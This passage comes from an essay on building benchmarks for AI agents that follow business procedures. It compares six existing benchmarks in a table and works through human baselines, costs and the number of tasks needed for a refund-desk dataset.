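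*AppSci-Bench* (2026) is a better example to follow, although it tests whether AI can build agents rather than whether it follows procedures. Each task was attempted by two people who hadn't written it, under conditions as close as practical to the agent's. They could question the same simulated business user, had a soft limit of four hours, and were scored the same way. On most tasks, the agent did worse than the better of the two people. Human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks, so the tasks that were hard for the agent were mostly hard for people too.

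For the refund items, the people should have worked in customer service but not at this shop, because a longtime employee would remember the $200 limit that the agent has to find. The people should have the same files and tools as the agent, and time to read the manual.

### Six benchmarks against the specification

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the rules | Tools | People who respond | What the checks cover |
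|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Over 900 cases | Written for the test | 167 | A customer makes the request | Final records, forbidden actions, required verifications |
| SOP-Maze | 397 tasks | Business logs | None | None | The answer |
| SOP-Bench | 2,411 tasks | Experts and a model | Mock-ups, 3 to 26 per procedure | None | The final output |
| HANDBOOK.md | 65 tasks | Adapted company policies | 82 | None | Final records, including forbidden actions |
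| CXBench | 120 tasks | Regulations and an institution's workflow | A set for each field | A simulated customer | Final records and steps |
| ORGWorld | 56 workdays | A simulated company's handbook | Nine business systems | 15 simulated colleagues | Results, forbidden actions and timing |

Different benchmarks have different strengths. HANDBOOK.md comes closest to the specification for documents, but it has no held-back tasks. CXBench is the most thorough about steps that leave no mark in the records. ORGWorld has the most people for an agent to deal with.

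SOPBench (Li et al.) has strong coverage, but it varies the facts of a case, whereas the twin varies the rule. Of the datasets in the table, SOP-Bench comes closest to varying difficulty within one kind of work, with its easy and hard referral procedures.

SOP-Maze has the procedures closest to real use. Wang and colleagues included a task only after at least three annotators had inspected it and agreed unanimously. But the benchmark gives models no tools, so it can't show whether a model that names the right next step would also carry it out.

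A builder could combine HANDBOOK.md's altered documents, CXBench's links between rules and evidence, and SOPBench's method of generating cases in a simulated company built in advance. Simply merging the six benchmarks would not produce the ideal dataset, because each has its own format and harness.

### Cost, and what to give up first

Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on their study, not counting pilot tests. Around $13,000 paid for 110 hours of experts' time, and the rest paid for running the agents and the grader. Expert time cost about $1,600 per task, and running and grading an agent cost about $26 per run. At those rates, the 460 tasks in the paired example would cost roughly $750,000 to build, and running one model four times on each would cost another $48,000.

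These estimates are probably too high for a refund desk. The experts spent part of their time comparing two sets of files, a step an ordinary benchmark wouldn't need, and pharmaceutical documents are long. Twins and variants also reuse most of an item's records. Running costs vary even more. GLM 5.2, a cheaper model, cost well under a dollar per run on HANDBOOK.md.

The first thing to give up is the ability to detect five-point differences between models. If exactly one of the two models being compared passes on 15% of the tasks, detecting a five-point difference takes about 460 tasks, while detecting a ten-point difference takes about 110. The smaller set is enough for most buyers, who care more about whether an agent makes unapproved payments than about whether it beats a close rival.

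The shop could also run most items fewer times. With r at 0.6, going from four runs of each task to two widens HANDBOOK.md's margin of error only from 9.8 to 10.4 points. The shop still needs many runs of some items to see whether the agent succeeds every time, so it could choose 20 that involve money and repeat those.

It can then vary the length and branching of only one procedure, and have people attempt only a sample of the items. Scripted replies can replace simulated colleagues wherever the agent asks something predictable, such as whether a supervisor approves a refund, and they are easier to repeat exactly.

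The dataset should keep the twins, the forbidden actions, the experts' independent answers and the held-back portion, even if that means having fewer items. Dropping the experts' review saves money at first, but someone then has to find the wrong answer keys after the scores are published.

A dataset builder can reasonably save effort by covering fewer kinds of work, but only if they also make narrower claims. Even for the same agent, scores varied widely between SOP-Bench's procedures, so a dataset made only of refund procedures can't support a claim about procedure following in general, though a shop that only wants a model to handle refunds doesn't need that claim.
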